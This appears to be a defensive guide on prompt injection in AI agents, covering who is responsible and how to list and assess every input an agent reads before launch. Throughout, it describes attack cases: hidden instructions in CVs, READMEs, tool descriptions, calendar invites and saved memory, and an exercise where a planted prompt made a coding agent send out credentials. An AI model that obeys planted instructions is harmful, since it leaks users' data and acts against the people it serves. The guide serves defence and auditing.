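# Responsibility for prompt injection in AI agents: listing and auditing the data sources an agent reads before launch

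## Agents, the parties who build them, and prompt injection

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses its own steps and uses tools to complete a task. Businesses use agents to sort incoming email, answer support tickets, fill in forms and fix bugs in code. Most of that work involves reading text that other people wrote, and an outsider can put instructions for an agent in a message or web page they expect it to read. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text that makes a model follow instructions its builder or user did not intend. Nobody has found a way to prevent it completely in current models, so much of the protection depends on the companies that decide what an agent may read and do. Several companies usually make these decisions for a single agent, and it can be hard to settle which of them should have stopped a given attack.

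### How an agent works

The word "agent" is still used loosely. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, acknowledged this in a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and listed some products that are called agents: assistants that run code, agents that browse the open web, coding agents, and groups of agents that work in parallel. In each case, the system decides what action to take and then takes it. Six national cyber security agencies from five countries give a similar account in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They add that agents work towards goals that nobody has fully specified, run without continuous human intervention, and sometimes create further agents for parts of a job.

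Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent runs in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts the plan, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. In its example, an employee asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks an expense category and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent doesn't know what the cap is, so it asks the employee whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. If the employee agrees, the agent reads the policy, changes its plan and continues.

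The "observe" step is the one that matters for security, because each pass through it brings new text into the model. The receipts come from hotels and restaurants, the error message from the expense software, and the policy from whoever can edit the shared drive. The employee wrote none of this text, but all of it can change what the agent does next. The loop exists to let observations change the agent's actions, and an agent that ignored them would be a fixed script.

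Anthropic divides an agent into four components. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness is the set of instructions and software around the model that runs its loop and applies guardrails. In the receipts example, it might include a rule to flag anything over a hundred dollars, or never to submit a claim without the employee's confirmation. The harness also carries the text so far from one turn to the next and converts the model's requests into a form other software can execute, so every action passes through it. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email, a calendar or the expense system. Without tools, Claude could read a receipt but not file it. The environment is where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach from there. The same agent can reach different data on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone.

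Anthropic points out that even a well-trained model can fail because of a carelessly built harness, a tool with too many permissions or an exposed environment, though public discussion tends to focus on the model. Different companies often control these components.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In September 2022, the programmer Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was given a passage to translate and instead followed a command inside it. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in the post *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022).

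The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, at first tied prompt injection closely to "jailbreaks", in which users get a model to break its safety rules. By 2025, according to SC Media, OWASP had broadened its definition and distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect forms. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the injected text into the system, while in indirect prompt injection, someone with no direct access to the agent places the text in content that the agent will later read.

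In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave a simple example of indirect prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In the example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score each CV against the requirements of a job. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve the application for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model also receives the hidden text and may follow it. The candidate doesn't need an account on the recruiter's system, because the recruiter invites everyone to send in a CV.

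OWASP defines prompt injection as an input, from an attacker or a legitimate user, that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. David C's definition, from the NCSC, describes it as something developers do when they join their own instructions to untrusted content in one prompt, then treat the response as if a robust boundary had separated the two. Both describe the same event, but the NCSC definition puts slightly more of the fault on the developer, which makes it harder for a builder to regard an injection as bad luck.

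Prompt injection against a CV scorer gives one candidate an undeserved interview, but against an agent it can do more because the agent has tools. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher and OWASP contributor, said at a London trade conference that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer and can now set off a chain of real actions on the user's behalf (reported in Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

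The frequency of prompt injection attacks is less clear than the alarm about them suggests. In August, practitioners again put prompt injection first in OWASP's (2026) ranking of risks to applications built on language models. It would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the difference to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clean attacks reach a public database. Anthropic argued in March 2026 that most attackers still make more money from phishing and ransomware than from going after agents, and that this will change as companies give agents more valuable access. The incident counts are consistent with either explanation. If Anthropic is right, a team can infer little about the next two years from the low number of incidents so far, and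 should base its plans on what its agent can do.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

The harness joins the builder's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has read into one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, adds it to the sequence and repeats. No separate mechanism marks some tokens as commands and others as material to work on. As David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". A model follows its builder's instructions because training has made that the likely continuation, and a sentence in a CV that the agent reads can shift the likelihoods in the same way.

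Prompt injection is usually compared to SQL injection, an attack on databases that is almost thirty years old. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. If a website looks up customers by name and the programmer builds each query by pasting the visitor's text into a line of SQL, a visitor can type SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer sends the database a query with a placeholder for the name, and the database parses the query before inserting the visitor's text, so the text cannot become a command.

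This works because SQL has a formal grammar, so a parser can tell code from data. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), the analogy breaks at this point because natural language has no such grammar and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Within days of naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection, but "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!"

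Builders can mark the untrusted parts of a prompt by putting a document between delimiters, labeling it as a document, or adding a warning that the model should not obey anything in it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities (2026)* calls these useful engineering practices that create no hard security boundary. This is because the label and the warning are also tokens, which the model weighs against the rest of the prompt.

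A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Current designs convert every token the same way, so instructions and data end up in one shared mathematical space. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in such models unless something enforces a separation between control and data. The proof does not measure how often attacks succeed, and a provider can reduce that rate substantially. It also does not rule out future designs that build the separation in.

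Even a clean separation between instructions and data would not solve the problem, because agents often need to follow instructions in what they read. The receipts agent, for example, is only useful if it applies the rules in the expense policy on the shared drive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives more technical cases, such as descriptions that tell an agent how to use a tool and add-on files that teach it a new skill. An agent therefore needs a dependable way to decide which instructions have authority. That depends on knowing where each instruction came from, which is hard to establish in present systems.

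For this reason David C prefers another old idea from computer security, the "confused deputy", which is a component with high privileges that can be tricked into acting for someone with fewer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrate it with an invented example, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments, which the attacker had no right to do. The logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions, so nobody notices for some time.

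Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose request it is carrying out. A language model has no reliable way to make that check, so David C calls it "inherently confusable" and treats prompt injection as a risk to reduce and live with. The NCSC's later advice is consistent with this view. In *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, Mascellino (2026) reported in August that it was urging sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for agents. Other writers have used the SQL comparison to argue about who is to blame for an injection, but whoever is to blame, the model does not enforce a boundary as the database does.

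### The parties

A typical agent involves five parties. The table shows what each one does and who would fill that role in the receipts example if the employee were using Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work.

| Party | What it does | In the receipts example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains the model and offers it to others | Anthropic |
| Application builder | Turns the model into a product by choosing its instructions, tools, data and permissions | Anthropic |
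| Connector supplier | Provides the software that lets the agent read from or act on another service | Whoever supplies the link to the expense system |
| Deploying organisation | Switches the product on and connects it to its own data | The employer |
| User | Gives the agent tasks and approves steps when it asks | The employee |

Connector suppliers are easy to forget, but whatever a connector returns goes straight into the model's token sequence. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, and anyone can write one. Anthropic warned in its submission that if a connector runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier can change how it behaves after a customer has approved it, and the agent cannot detect the change. Installing the connector on the customer's own machine reduces this risk because it stays at a version the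 customer can inspect.

One company can have several of these roles. Anthropic makes both models and products, so it appears twice in the table. A bank that pays for access to a model, writes its own support agent and runs it on customer records is both application builder and deploying organisation. In a small firm, the user may also decide which connectors to add, which a larger firm would leave to its IT department. It therefore makes more sense to assign duties by role than by company, and a company with two roles has both sets of duties.

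Official guidance recommends that organisations settle responsibility in advance, but does not settle it for them. The agencies behind the Australian document address developers, vendors and operators separately, and recommend that an organisation's policies define legal accountability and name an owner for the risk. Under Singapore's framework for agentic AI, organisations should clarify how risk and obligations are divided between them and outside parties such as model developers, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. Anthropic writes that security against injection depends on "choices made by every party involved", which is true but does not specify what any one party should do.

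A team about to launch an agent has to work out what the agent reads, what an instruction planted there could do, and who is responsible for it. Even the simple receipts agent reads photographs, system messages, a policy document and the descriptions of its own tools, each from a different author. The damage a command hidden in a hotel receipt could do depends on whether the agent can submit claims without confirmation and on what else it can open or send. Several parties may be responsible. The employer chose to connect the shared drive, Anthropic wrote the harness and trained the model, and the supplier of the expense connector may not know what either of them decided.

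## Listing the external inputs an agent reads

An audit of an agent starts with a list of everything that can put text in front of the model. An external input, also called a data source, is any content in the model's context that comes from outside the builder's fixed instructions. The context is the whole sequence of tokens that the harness sends to the model for one step. Instructions are fixed if the builder wrote them and they change only when the builder ships a new version. A quick test is whether the text could be different tomorrow without a new release. For an agent that reviews expense claims, a hotel receipt is an external input because its wording could change in this way, while the builder's rule to flag claims over a hundred dollars is a fixed instruction.

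The definition of an external input is deliberately wide. It includes the user's own messages, though most users mean no harm, and documents that the deploying organisation writes for itself. It also includes text inserted into the builder's prompt from elsewhere. For example, a prompt might open with the employee's name and job title, which the harness copies from a staff directory that employees can edit. The directory is an external input because the builder didn't write the job title, even though they wrote the sentence around it. Whether anyone could do harm through a job title can be assessed once the list is complete.

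### Kinds of input

Google's *Focus on Agents*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), describes the components of an agent and the risks at each one. It separates the builder's system instructions from user queries, memory, tools, retrieved content and context that the application collects automatically, such as sensor readings or the contents of recently opened documents. Teams easily forget this automatically collected context because nobody gives it to the agent directly. The table below divides the inputs into narrower categories and shows how each one usually reaches the agent.

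| Input | Everyday example | What usually brings it into the context |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and pasted text | An employee pastes in a colleague's instructions | The user |
| Uploaded files | A traveller attaches a photo of a hotel receipt | The user |
| Email | A supplier sends an invoice to a shared inbox | The agent's search, or the arrival of the message |
| Calendar entries | A client's invitation has an agenda in its notes | The agent's search, or the application |
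| Web pages | A hotel's site explains its cancellation terms | The agent, during the task |
| Retrieved documents | A search of the shared drive returns the expense policy | The agent or the harness |
| Tickets and web forms | A customer describes a fault in a support form | The arrival of the ticket |
| Code repositories | A README file explains how to install a library | The agent, during the task |
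| Tool results | The expense system returns an error message | The harness, after a tool call |
| Tool descriptions | A connector's supplier explains what its "submit" function does | The harness, often at startup |
| Configuration files | A project's settings tell a coding agent which checks to run | The harness, often at startup |
| Saved memory | A note from last month gives the employee's cost centre | The harness, often at startup |
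| Output of other agents | A research agent sends back a summary of ten web pages | The harness, after the other agent finishes |

These kinds of input overlap. An agent usually opens an email by calling a tool, so the email is also a tool result, and a support ticket may have a file attached. An input's origin matters more than its label. A team that records only "email tool results" has listed how the emails reach the agent but not who sends them.

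The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google's security team named emails, documents and calendar invites as carriers of indirect prompt injection in June 2025. Calendar entries are probably the easiest of these to overlook. Google gives the example of a rule hidden in a calendar invite that opens the user's front door when the user later says an unrelated word. Someone investigating the open door might not think to check the calendar. Google also points out in a white paper on secure agents that inputs can be images or audio, so an inventory limited to text would miss inputs such as a photographed receipt.

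Pasted text should be listed separately from typed text because the person who submits a message may not have written it, though the harness may be unable to tell the two apart. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal security exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked the employee to run it. The employee ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could read files on the employee's machine and use the network. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 retries. In this direct injection, the instructions came through the user, whereas Anthropic's model-level defences look for departures from what the user wants. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files the agent could read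 and which network destinations it could reach would have stopped the attack.

A tool's description is an input even if the agent never uses the tool. The harness typically sends the model a short description of each available tool so that it can choose among them, and the tool's supplier usually writes that description. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes malicious MCP servers that extract data through instructions hidden in these descriptions. A description can also steer an agent without containing a command. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and recommend a standard format without persuasive language.

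### The connector and the data it carries

Security teams know how to vet a connector's software, but an approved connector can still deliver malicious content. Anthropic gives the example of a connector to GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share code. The connector can pass every malware check and work correctly, yet still load a README in which somebody has planted instructions straight into the model's context.

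Anthropic distinguishes two risks that come with any outside resource. The first is that a connector's code does something harmful when it runs. Teams reduce that risk by reading the source, checking signatures and pinning the version so that no update is installed without approval. The second is prompt injection through the content the connector returns, which those checks don't reduce. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, likewise describes a compromised tool as both a code threat and a route for injection. It reports that some developers now route connections through directories of vetted tools. A directory makes a malicious connector less likely, but a vetted connector can still return injected instructions, such as those in the README of a stranger's repository.

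The inventory needs a row for each source of text, and one connector will often need several. A GitHub connector may return README files, code comments, bug reports from the public and review notes from colleagues. An email connector returns messages from staff, messages from strangers, and attachments that the sender may have received from someone else. A sensible rule is to split a row whenever different people can write the text. Each connector's tool descriptions and error messages also need a row, since its supplier writes them.

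Some connectors fetch data from sources that their names do not suggest. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* notes that plugins may call external data sources. If a travel connector returns hotel reviews from a partner site, for example, the inventory should include the reviewers as well as the travel company. The builder may have to ask the supplier or read the connector's output to discover these sources.

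### Finding every input

No single method finds everything, so a team should combine four and compare the results. The easiest starting point is the list of tools and connectors in the agent's configuration. For each one, the team asks what text it can return and where that text comes from. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a trusted registry of third-party components, and an organisation that has one can use it to begin this step. They also recommend a registry of agents, which the organisation should periodically reconcile with the agents actually running. The same check works for connectors, since users may have added some that aren't on any central list.

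A tool list leaves out text that the harness inserts without calling a tool. To find this text, a programmer starts at the line of code that sends the context to the model. Each piece of text there is either fixed wording in the product or the content of a variable, and the programmer traces each variable back to its source. In the receipts agent, this might turn up the employee's job title, the names of uploaded files, a summary of the earlier conversation and the error messages from the expense system. A team that buys its harness may not be able to read the code. If so, it will have to ask the supplier and rely more on logs.

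The team checks the inventory against logs of real runs by taking the full context from a sample of model calls and matching every passage to a row. If a passage has no matching row, it came from an input that the inventory is missing. Rows that match no passage may describe a rare event or an unused connector that the team could remove. The sample should include failed tasks, because errors and retries add text that doesn't appear when a run goes smoothly.

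The logs need to record the model's inputs as well as the agent's actions. Anthropic warns that a hijacked agent's action log, like the procurement agent's, shows only authorised calls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend recording tool results in a form people can read, though they concede that agent logs grow large, repetitive and loosely structured. Google also notes that logs can pick up sensitive data from connected services, such as calendar entries. Using a test account with invented data avoids some of this privacy risk, but it will not show the unusual inputs that real customers send.

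The last method is to record what the agent loads at startup. The team starts the agent in a fresh environment without a task and logs every file it opens and every server it contacts. All of this happens before the user asks for anything, and possibly before the user has agreed to anything. The test is worth repeating in a folder or account that an outsider has prepared, because some agents look for settings wherever they start. Microsoft's open Agent Control Specification defines standard hooks for checking policies across an agent's lifecycle. A builder whose framework has such hooks can use them at startup and before each model call to record inputs for the inventory.

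### Settings that load before the user agrees

Startup needs separate attention. Claude Code prompts developers to confirm that they trust a folder when they open it, but between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in which code ran before the user had consented to anything.

In the most direct case, a developer copies a repository to their machine to review someone's proposed change. The repository's project settings file defines a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point. Claude Code read project settings during startup, before it displayed the trust prompt, so an attacker's hook would run before the developer could refuse. In the other two cases, Claude Code also processed input from the folder too early. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code parse or execute the project's configuration only after the user accepts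 the trust prompt.

The harness ran the hook as a command and the model had no part in the decision, so the hook was not strictly a prompt injection. A team that listed only what reaches the model's context would have missed it, so the inventory should also cover files that the harness acts on directly. The same folder can hold both these files and files that the model reads. Claude Code, for example, also loads CLAUDE.md files, which contain standing instructions for the model.

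The timing of each read matters as much as the list of files. The product had a trust question and its settings file was known, but it read the file before asking the question. Anthropic advises builders to treat listening for connections from the same machine, loading a configuration and opening a project the way they treat a request from the internet. An inventory can support this by recording whether each input loads before or after the user consents.

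### Inputs that other agents and earlier sessions leave behind

After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in an internal Slack thread to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack, so the prompt could reach them even though nobody had aimed it at them. The staff added a canary string to the thread, a distinctive piece of text that would show whether any agent had read it.

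Those employees needed to know which agents read the channel, and an inventory drawn up one agent at a time would not have shown them. The deploying organisation therefore needs to be able to search its inventories by source as well as by agent. The builder of any one agent can't do this, because the builder doesn't know what else the organisation has connected. The search should also cover security tools, because an agent that helps to investigate attacks reads bug reports, samples of malicious text and logs.

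Saved memory creates a similar problem over time. An agent with memory writes notes during one session, and the harness loads them in the next. If the agent saves a planted instruction, the harness reloads it every session, even after someone has deleted the email or page it came from. The Frontier Model Forum describes agents carrying a flawed premise forward indefinitely. Anthropic includes in persistent state some things that builders may not think of as memory, such as standing instruction files, folders the user has mounted, and the working directories of scheduled and long-running agents. It expects classifiers that screen this material at the start of a session to become more common.

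Research on memory attacks still has gaps. Chu reviewed 116 papers and cites one attack, MINJA, which planted entries in an agent's memory with 98.2% success using only queries to the agent. That figure doesn't measure harm, which requires an entry to change the agent's behaviour later. Chu also found that none of the benchmarks in the review tested attacks that build up across sessions, so a good score on a standard test is little evidence that an agent's memory is secure. In the inventory, a team should record which other inputs can lead the agent to save something, whether users share the memory store, and how to inspect and delete an entry. Google lists poor isolation between users as a separate memory risk, because an entry planted by one user could then reach another.

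The row for a sub-agent, an agent that handles one part of a larger job, should name the sources it reads as well as the sub-agent itself. Builders sometimes give untrusted reading to a sub-agent. This can be a good safeguard, because a sub-agent that reads ten hotel websites and returns only a price and a date for each has little room to pass on an instruction. But Anthropic warns that it creates a new way in for injections if the main agent trusts the sub-agent's output more than a raw web page because the output came from "us". A free-text summary of a poisoned page may repeat the page's instructions. Listing a sub-agent's sources takes some work in larger systems, where, according to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, operators can't always see how agents pass tasks to one another.

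### Remote tools that change after approval

Suppliers can change the connectors they host, so a team's list can become inaccurate even if the team changes nothing. Anthropic addresses this in its own connector directory by continuing to review connectors after listing them. It recommends treating any connector outside the directory as untrusted and running it first with fake data, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little damage.

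A trial with fake data shows only how the tool behaved during the trial. The supplier, or an attacker who breaks into the supplier's servers, could change the tool later. To catch some of these changes, a team can save the tool descriptions it approved and compare them with the current ones each time the agent connects. If a description has changed, the agent can stop until someone has read the new one. The comparison won't detect a change in what the tool returns or where it gets its data if the descriptions stay the same.

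Installing a connector locally guards against silent changes to its code, but the data it fetches can still change. For example, a pinned GitHub connector still fetches the current version of a README. The inventory should therefore record separately whether the connector's code can change and whether its data can.

### What each record contains

These cases suggest which fields to include in each row. A row should be short enough for a team to keep up to date and specific enough for someone who did not build the agent to find and check the input.

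| Field | What the team writes down |
|---|---|
| Input | A specific name, such as "README files in public repositories", not "GitHub" |
| Route | The connector, file path or piece of code that brings it in |
| Loading | At startup, on an event or during a task, and whether before or after the user consents |
| Form | Text, image or audio, and whether the writer has free text or fixed choices |
| Writers | Every person or system able to put text there |
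| Original sources | For summaries, memory and sub-agent output, the inputs behind them |
| Persistence | Whether the agent saves any of it, where, and how to delete it |
| Supplier and version | Who runs the connector, whether the team can pin it, and the approval date |
| Evidence | The code and the log entry that show the input arriving |
| Owner and last check | The person who keeps the row correct, and the date they last did so |

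The writers field takes the most thought, and the rest of the audit depends on it. At this stage, a team only needs to name the writers or enter "unknown". An "unknown" is more useful than a guess because it shows the next person where to look. The evidence field lets a reviewer distinguish an input that someone has seen in a log from one that a designer remembers planning.

### What published inventories and guides ask for

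The closest published model for this record is the Agent Bill of Materials (AgBOM), described in OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM*. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a program's components that lets customers check for known flaws. An AgBOM covers an agent's software packages, models, tools, memory, knowledge sources, MCP servers and the other agents it has discovered. For a knowledge source, OWASP lists a name, a description, a schema and details of how the agent searches it. For memory, the fields include type, size and path. Neither has a field for who can write the content. The standard is also unfinished, and OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX*, which adapts it to a common SBOM format, is still marked "work in progress".

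In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI. One element, "system data flow", covers links between components, the external services a system uses, communication between agents, and two-way exchange with outside services such as web search. Another covers the types of input and output a system handles. A builder who filled in both thoroughly would have much of the information needed for the route and form columns. The elements are voluntary, and ANSSI, France's cyber security agency, expects them to change with the technology (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

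The AI elements are in addition to the minimum elements for ordinary software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer readers to the 2025 edition of the software elements, but the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners released an update in July, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). A team starting now should use the 2026 edition.

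Bills of materials grew out of the need to track components, which have a maker and a version number. The format is poorly suited to a customer inbox, which has thousands of authors and no version. Automated tools don't solve this problem either. OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) presents a generator that produces an inventory for models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. This helps a team identify the model it is running, but the generator cannot list the mail the agent will read.

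A team can check its inventory of inputs against threat-modelling guides, which catalogue threats to agents and language model applications. OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, along with version 1.1 of its guide to agent threats and mitigations. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that the Top 10 includes a category for compromised tools, prompts, plugins and agents. OWASP's separate list for language model applications has a 2026 edition, dated August 3. If a team's inventory contains no plugins, for example, the agentic list's mention of them is a reason to check whether the agent has none or someone missed them.

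Google's SAIF map names most of the kinds of input a team should look for. The seven questions in Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* include whether the agent keeps a clear record of its actions, inputs and outputs, and whether it screens incoming requests for attacks, but none covers listing the agent's inputs before launch. Google's development primer has questions about the sources of training data, including whether there is a way to verify that nobody has tampered with them. These questions would work equally well for the documents an agent reads while it works.

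OWASP is more specific than the others about when to update an inventory. It calls for revising an AgBOM whenever an agent, MCP server, knowledge source, tool, memory or model is added or removed, or its capabilities change. A team can adopt those triggers but should add one for changes in access. If a company opens its policy folder to contractors, a new group of people can write to it, even though the agent's connector, folder and capabilities haven't changed.

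## Judging whether an input can carry instructions

For each row of the inventory, the team next has to decide whether somebody could use that input to give the agent instructions. Four questions are enough to decide most cases: who can write to the input, whether it can hold free text, whether that text reaches the model unchanged, and whether anyone reviews it first. An inventory may have dozens of rows, too many for most teams to examine equally closely, so the questions that take the least work come first. The inventory already names the writers, and the data format usually shows whether the input can hold free text, but the last two questions require someone to read code or watch how people work.

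The answers show whether an injection is possible, but not how likely it is or how much harm it would do. For example, a staff directory that only a resentful employee might misuse can carry instructions, and so can a web page that anyone can edit.

### The four questions

The team starts by comparing the writers listed in the row with the people entitled to direct the agent. For the receipts agent, those are the employee who gives it the task and the managers who set expense policy. If nobody else can write to an input, any instruction in it comes from someone with the right to give it, and the team can go on to the next row. The comparison has to use actual permissions rather than normal practice, because two people may maintain a shared folder that the whole company can edit. Administrators count as writers, and so does any software that copies text in from elsewhere. If the writers field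 says "unknown", the team treats it as "anyone" until somebody finds out who can write to the input.

Free text is any field in which writers can put words they choose. It often includes file names, job titles and error messages, though people rarely think of these as messages. It excludes an approval status with three permitted values, which has no room for a sentence. The classification depends on what the software enforces, so if a form shows a menu of countries but the server accepts any text, the country field is free text.

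Text often passes through other software on its way to the model, which may translate it, shorten it or strip out its formatting. An instruction can survive all of these changes, so the test is whether a sentence could get through, even if the software alters the text. Some conversions make the model more likely to follow the instruction. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, took 100 instructions they had found on real web pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, but in only 1.1% when they received its HTML, the code behind the page. The HTML shows that a passage is hidden from visitors, and conversion to plain text removes that information. About a fifth of the HTML runs ended in errors, mostly because the pages were too long for some models,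 but these errors are too few to explain the difference.

Converting an input rules out an injection only if the output can't contain a sentence. For example, a harness might pass on only the date, amount and currency code from an invoice, and reject any value that doesn't fit its expected format.

Review counts if a person checks the content before it reaches the agent, sees everything the model will receive, and can block it. Many reviews fail because the reviewer is shown less than the model receives. About 87% of the planted instructions that Khodayari and Acharya found were invisible to an ordinary visitor, so an employee who checked those pages in a browser would have missed most of the instructions.

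Approving the agent's actions is different from checking its inputs, because the user judges what the agent proposes to do and may never see the text that prompted it. It is also a weak check. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew.

Software can do some of the reviewing. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, tool calls go through proxies that can inspect a result before it enters the model's context. Anthropic notes that a small, fast model can do the inspecting, and prefers to inspect results live, despite the delay, because an attack may not be visible in the logs afterwards. Any such classifier misses some attacks, so a team can record the screening in the inventory but should still mark the input as able to carry instructions.

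### Authenticated senders, trusted systems and trustworthy content

Teams sometimes label an input "trusted" without saying what they trust about it. They may mean that the sender is authenticated, for example by a password or digital signature. They may mean that the system is trusted, so they have good reason to think it works as designed and delivers content unaltered. Or they may mean that the content is trustworthy and nothing in it would lead the agent to act against the user's wishes.

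Authenticating the sender, like approving a connector, does not ensure that a message is free of instructions for the agent. A real customer may write such an instruction on purpose or forward one without noticing, and someone else may be using the customer's account.

Sellers are a common case, because they have a legitimate reason to write to the agent and an interest in what it does. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant running GPT-5 that helped simulated users choose among three options. The provider of one option could write only the content attached to that option. It couldn't change the facts on record, see the user's private information or give the assistant new permissions. When the content included directions for the assistant, the simulated users chose the provider's option more often in all 18 combinations of test environment and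 user model. The average increases in the three environments were 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points.

Those users were language models, so the figures do not predict how real customers would behave. But checking the provider's identity and the product facts would not have revealed anything wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that permission to publish such content "does not imply authority to direct the user's agent".

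It helps to record what each writer may legitimately tell the agent. A supplier may tell it how much an invoice is for, but not who must approve the payment. "Supplier: amounts, dates and item descriptions" is a more useful entry than "trusted", because a programmer can turn it into a rule and a reviewer can notice when a message goes beyond it.

### Six hard cases

The table applies the four questions to six inputs as a typical company might set them up. Only the numeric field is judged unable to carry instructions, and that judgment depends on how the software handles the field.

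| Input | Writers | Free text? | Reaches the model unchanged? | Reviewed first? | Can carry instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal wiki that all staff can edit | Every employee, and anyone using an employee's account | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Signed supplier invoice | The supplier | Yes, in descriptions and notes | Yes | Sometimes, often after the agent has read it | Yes |
| Calendar invitation from a stranger | Anyone who has the user's address | Yes, in the title and notes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
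| Numeric field | Whoever fills in the form | No | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Image containing text | Whoever made or edited the image | Yes | Usually | A glance at most | Yes |
| Summary written by another agent | Everyone who wrote its sources | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Yes |

**The wiki** can carry instructions even though the company knows who its staff are. "All staff" may include contractors and temporary workers, and employees paste in material from customers and websites. The answer changes if the agent reads only page versions that a named editor has approved. An approval that carries over to later edits doesn't help, because the agent would read the new wording before the editor did. A company could also limit the agent to a small set of pages, such as current policies, that only their owners can edit.

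A signed invoice is the clearest case of an input from an authenticated sender. A valid signature shows that someone with the supplier's key signed the document and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show who wrote the notes at the bottom, which may come from the supplier's sales staff or from a customer whose order the supplier copied in. The invoice cannot carry instructions if the harness extracts only the number, date and amount, then looks up the bank account in the company's own records. If the agent also needs the item descriptions to code the expense, it has to read free text, and the invoice can carry instructions again.

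**A calendar invitation** lets any stranger put text where the agent will read it if the calendar adds invitations before the user accepts them. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a controlled test in which researchers used a single malicious invitation to make Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, reveal a user's saved passwords. Showing the agent only accepted invitations reduces the number of people whose text reaches it, but users often accept a meeting based on its title without reading the notes. If the agent's job is to find free time, it needs only the start and end times of each meeting, and limiting it to those leaves no room for an instruction.

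A numeric field can't hold a sentence if the database rejects anything but a number. A spreadsheet column labeled "amount" can, if people are able to type entries like "see note" in it. Even when the field accepts only numbers, text can get through if the software repeats a rejected entry in its error message. A valid number can still be false, and an inflated amount on a claim may lead the agent to pay too much, but the remedy is to check the figure against another record. A team that treats every false value as an injection will lose track of which inputs can redirect the agent.

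**An image containing text** can carry instructions if the model accepts images or if other software extracts the words first. On a hotel receipt, the instructions could be in the printed footer, or somebody could have added them by editing the photograph. An employee who only checks that the picture shows a receipt hasn't reviewed its text. As with the invoice, the image can't carry instructions to the agent if the agent receives only a checked date and amount. But the footer could mislead the component that extracts these values if that component is a model, so ordinary code has to enforce the formats.

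**A summary by another agent** can carry instructions from anyone who can write to one of its sources. If the agent summarised nine internal documents and one public web page, the public could put instructions in the summary, so the team should treat it like the public page. If code restricts the agent's output to fixed fields and rejects anything else, the main agent may still receive false data, such as a wrong price, but it can't receive a new task.

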